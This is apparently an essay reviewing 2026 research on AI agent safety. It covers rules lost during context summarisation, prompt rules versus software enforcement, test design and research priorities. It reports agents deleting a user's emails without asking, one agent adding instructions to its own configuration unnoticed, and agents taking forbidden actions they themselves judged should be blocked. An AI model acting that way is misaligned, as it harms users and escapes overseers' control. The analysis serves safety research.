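Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider open-ended systems, which have no fixed goal and keep producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to understand. If someone studies such a system until March and then stops, it will eventually produce something harder to predict than its April output, however much they have learned. A safety test in March can therefore show that April's output is acceptable without showing that December's is. Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety research has to come before these systems are widely deployed,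 and that testing has to continue for as long as the systems run.

Few people use fully open-ended systems, which is an obvious weakness of this argument. Sheth and colleagues reply that ordinary agents already show early signs of the problem. In one case they describe, an agent running on software called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These are individual reports, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. But the second case shows why a single test is not enough for an agent that can edit its own instructions, since it may change them after passing.

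### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

In the email case, the instruction to ask first existed only as text. The user could instead have removed the agent's permission to delete emails. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) treats prompts as advisory and recommends software that blocks any action that breaks a rule.

Written rules can disappear during long jobs because a model can only take in a certain amount of text. When the transcript approaches that limit, the harness usually has the model summarise its work so far, then discards the original. Engineers call this compaction. The summary tends to record finished and remaining work, and can easily leave out the rules about what the agent must not do.

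In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect on seven models. Each run began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent did ordinary work until the harness summarised the history, then received a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. No model broke a rule while the full history was available. After one summary, models broke the rule in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent when they had never received it. Chen had other AI models check whether the summary had kept the rule in 81 of the runs. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary had kept it, but did in 40 per cent of the other 63.

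Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only six for general norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models tend to follow without being told. Chen kept the summaries very short, so the increase may be smaller in products that allow longer ones. A simple remedy, having the harness repeat the rule after every summary, reduced violations to zero. Compliance didn't decline at all for rules in the system message, a set of standing instructions that many harnesses preserve in full.

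The same loss occurs in longer and more realistic jobs. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth. In records of real sessions with coding agents, summaries left out instructions on how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as they left out descriptions of what to build. An agent won't necessarily break a rule missing from its summary, since it may never have a reason to.

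*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a lost rule leads to harm. The researchers ran five models through 1,800 simulated jobs in 16 work settings, such as issuing refunds or restoring a database. In six of the settings, they independently varied whether the agent was under time pressure, still had the rule, and could take the forbidden action. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed. The table shows how often agents broke the rule, based on 300 runs per figure.

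| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent still has the rule | 0% | 9% |
| Agent has lost the rule | 0% | 55% |

Time pressure raised the overall rate by only three percentage points. In the other ten settings, agents that no longer had the rule broke it in 62 per cent of runs, and restoring it reduced this to zero. In four settings that Ying and colleagues examined further, agents never broke the rule when a summary kept it, but broke it in 87 per cent of runs when the summary omitted it.

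The study doesn't show how often rules go missing, because the researchers removed them on purpose. The first column is also zero by definition, since the researchers counted only forbidden actions that took effect. The zeros still illustrate the main advantage of enforcement, which is that an agent can't do what its software makes impossible, even if it has forgotten the rule. The 9 per cent is a separate reason for concern, because in those 28 of 300 runs the agent broke the rule despite having its complete text.

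A second experiment may help explain such cases. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 60 scenarios in which an action was possible but violated the stated policy. They asked each model whether to block the action and, separately, which action it would take. The number of scenarios in which a model correctly answered that the action should be blocked but still chose it was 16 for Qwen3-32B, 35 for Mistral Small 3.2, and all 60 for Gemma 3.

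The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to strengthen the judgement that the action was wrong. This had less than 4 per cent as much effect on the choice of action as intervening on the choice directly. Training a model to recognise unsafe actions may therefore not stop it from taking them. But stating plainly in the prompt that the action was blocked strongly changed the models' preferences, which suggests that a separate checker could help by passing its verdict back to the agent. The experiment scored preferences among simulated actions in three fairly small models from 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

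### What enforcement can't settle

Software enforcement stops more deliberate attacks than written rules do, but it makes agents less useful. *AIRGuard* (2026) reports tests in which adding a written policy reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22 to 17 per cent, and a software guard reduced it to 4 per cent. The guard also reduced the share of useful work that agents completed from 86 to 75 per cent.

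Software also can't enforce a rule that nobody has stated precisely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of the instruction "handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Somebody has to turn the request into named resources, permitted operations and limits on value and time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that enforcement then guarantees only that the agent obeys the formal rule, which may differ from what the agent's owner meant.

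Even a correct rule may be too crude. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) notes that a block on unapproved addresses doesn't stop an agent from telling an approved contact too much. Many rules also depend on the order of events, which a simple list of permitted actions can't express. *FAVA* (2026) examined developers' instruction files for coding agents and found that 90 per cent of the projects had rules of this kind, such as running the tests before saving a change to the shared code.

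In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose "delegation envelopes", within which an agent may act alone. For example, an AI travel agent could reserve a new flight without asking if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is at most $200. It would ask about an increase close to that limit and refer any international trip to a person. They add that an organisation may need to forbid combinations of permitted steps, such as one person both drafting and approving a payment. This is another case of the problem of the two oracles. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it on a working system.

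*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed existing permission systems and found none that combined little effort for users, formally defined rules and reliable enforcement, and none whose enforcement code had been formally verified. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving an agent's permissions from its task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test doesn't also gain access to the system that publishes the software. It also notes that nobody has tested runtime checks in software projects, where documentation is full of genuine commands that the checks could mistake for attacks.

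### What simplified tests can miss

Tests in simplified settings can make an agent look more useful than it is. Salle and colleagues point out that most long tests have a fixed goal, involve no user and let the agent save its work to disk, so it can read its own files to recover most of what a summary drops. In real work, many instructions exist only in the conversation. The two models with the largest text limits scored about the same however often the harness summarised their work, so the scores alone would not have shown a company that the summaries were losing rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also warns that an agent may score well while ignoring security policies or skipping a confirmation that a real customer would insist on.

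Simplified tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. If Ying and colleagues had tested only settings where the forbidden action was impossible, they would have recorded 600 runs without a violation. Small tests can miss rare failures. Even 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1 per cent, which would mean 100 failures a day for a company that runs its agent 10,000 times a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that test scores alone don't reliably predict how a system behaves in real use, and that some harms appear only after deployment.

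Tests can also make an agent look less useful than it is, if its questions go unanswered, or more dangerous, if researchers remove a rule that a commercial product would have kept. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about deployment based on a test should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. For example, a test of a shopping agent might use realistic web pages but pretend money and no fraudulent sellers. It may show that the agent can find its way around an online shop, but not that its owner can safely give it a bank card.

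Better tests would change one constraint at a time and keep the model and task the same. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| What changes | First setting | Second setting | What to measure besides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Five refund tools | The same tools and a web browser | Actions outside the task |
| Information | Complete policy and order records | One record missing, customer unclear | Questions asked, wrong guesses |
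| Duration | Ten steps | 500 steps, with several summaries | Rules lost and rules broken |
| Approval | A person approves refunds above £100 | Software approves them | Wrong refunds paid, good ones refused |

Changing one constraint at a time shows which of them matters, but it can miss dangerous combinations. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, the risk was 0 per cent when the agent lost the rule but the forbidden action was impossible, and 9 per cent when the action was possible but the agent still had the rule. Adding these would have suggested a risk of 9 per cent for both changes together, but it was actually 55 per cent. With four constraints at two settings each, a full test covers 16 combinations, which takes 4,800 runs at 300 runs each. Testing only a baseline and four single changes takes 1,500. Testers who can't run the full test could start with the pairs most likely to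 matter, such as long duration and powerful tools.

### Choosing a project before the answer is known

Suppose a research team has to choose between two projects. Project A improves a method that works only while agents are tightly constrained. It is worth 10 if constraints persist and 1 if they don't. Project B studies agents with open tools, and is worth 4 if constraints persist and 6 if they don't. The numbers are invented, but the comparison works the same way with any others.

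Let p be the probability that constraints go. The expected values are

A: 10(1 − p) + 1p = 10 − 9p

B: 4(1 − p) + 6p = 4 + 2p

The two are equal when 6 = 11p, so A is better if p is below 6/11, or about 55 per cent. The break-even point is above one half because A's advantage if constraints persist (six points) is larger than B's if they disappear (five).

A third project, C, builds something useful in both cases, such as a way to reverse agents' mistakes. In this example, it is worth 6 if constraints persist and 5 if they go.

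| Chance that constraints go | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Project C is the best choice only when p is between 50 and 67 per cent. Work that is useful either way therefore suits a team that is very unsure, but a team with a confident forecast does better to specialise. The right p also depends on the job. A team working on coding agents might reasonably use 80 per cent and choose B, while a team working on hospital systems might use 20 per cent and choose A.

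Waiting for better evidence can be worse than starting now. At p = 50 per cent, a team that knew the answer in advance would choose A half the time and B the other half, for an average value of 8, compared with 5.5 from starting A today. But if the answer becomes clear only in 2031 and the project takes five years, a team that waits will finish in 2036. If the result has lost half its value by then, waiting is worth 4 on average. Waiting is better only if the late result keeps more than 69 per cent of its value (5.5/8). A project that takes six months can wait almost until the answer arrives, so the choice of a long project depends much more on today's forecasts than the choice of a short one does.

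### Three recommendations and their objections

People who expect limits to disappear soon, such as Sheth and colleagues, recommend preparing for open use now. The strongest objection is that research aimed at future systems may solve the wrong problem. For example, both oracle designs assume a system that pursues reward while it runs, but the agents that companies now sell are language models that have mostly finished training before anyone uses them. Sheth and colleagues can reply that agents with open tools already exist, so researchers can study real failures, such as lost instructions, instead of imagined ones. That is a good answer for the agents of the next few years, but a weaker one for much more capable systems, whose failures may be quite different.

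Others recommend improving limits because many of them will last, as Farrell and colleagues' work on autonomous systems suggests. Critics object that competition will lead owners to drop limits, leaving the research with nothing to protect. But whether owners keep a limit depends partly on how much of a burden it is, and research can reduce that burden, as OpenAI did by training on stored web pages. In the example above, a team that puts p at 60 per cent should prefer B, with a value of 5.2, to A, with 4.6. If A would itself reduce the burden enough to lower p to 45 per cent, its value rises to 5.95 and the team should choose A. Making limits less of a burden doesn't stop capable agents from breaking them, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so research also has to test whether limits hold.

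The remaining recommendation is to fund work that is useful either way. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare it to traffic safety, where training makes each driver better but everyone also relies on traffic lights and speed cameras. Their proposals for agents include:

- **Identity binding**, which links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The name need not be public.
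- **Agent IDs**, which tell others which agent they are dealing with and can carry certificates, for example about which tools it may use.
- **Oversight layers**, which let people or software monitor an agent's actions and step in.
- **Incident reports**, through which people or other agents can report harm.
- **Rollbacks**, which undo an agent's actions.

Rollbacks show why such work stays useful. If a bank can reverse three in four mistaken payments of £2,000, the average cost of a mistake falls from £2,000 to £500, whether or not a person approved the payment. Rollbacks save more in total if approvals disappear and mistakes become more common. They don't help with actions that nobody can reverse.

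The most serious objection to funding this work is that companies will do much of it anyway. Customers want to monitor their agents and undo mistakes, so a charity or government that pays for these features may add little to what the market would have produced. But companies have much less reason to build the parts that mainly protect outsiders. A shop gains little from a shared system for reporting harm that its agent did to somebody else, and an agent ID is useless until other companies recognise it. Chan and colleagues suggest that funders with few resources could start with oversight layers and rollbacks, because these help even if hardly anyone else adopts them, but these are also the features companies are most likely to build themselves. Public money may therefore do more good in shared identification and incident reporting. That work needs to start early because many organisations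 would have to agree on common standards first.
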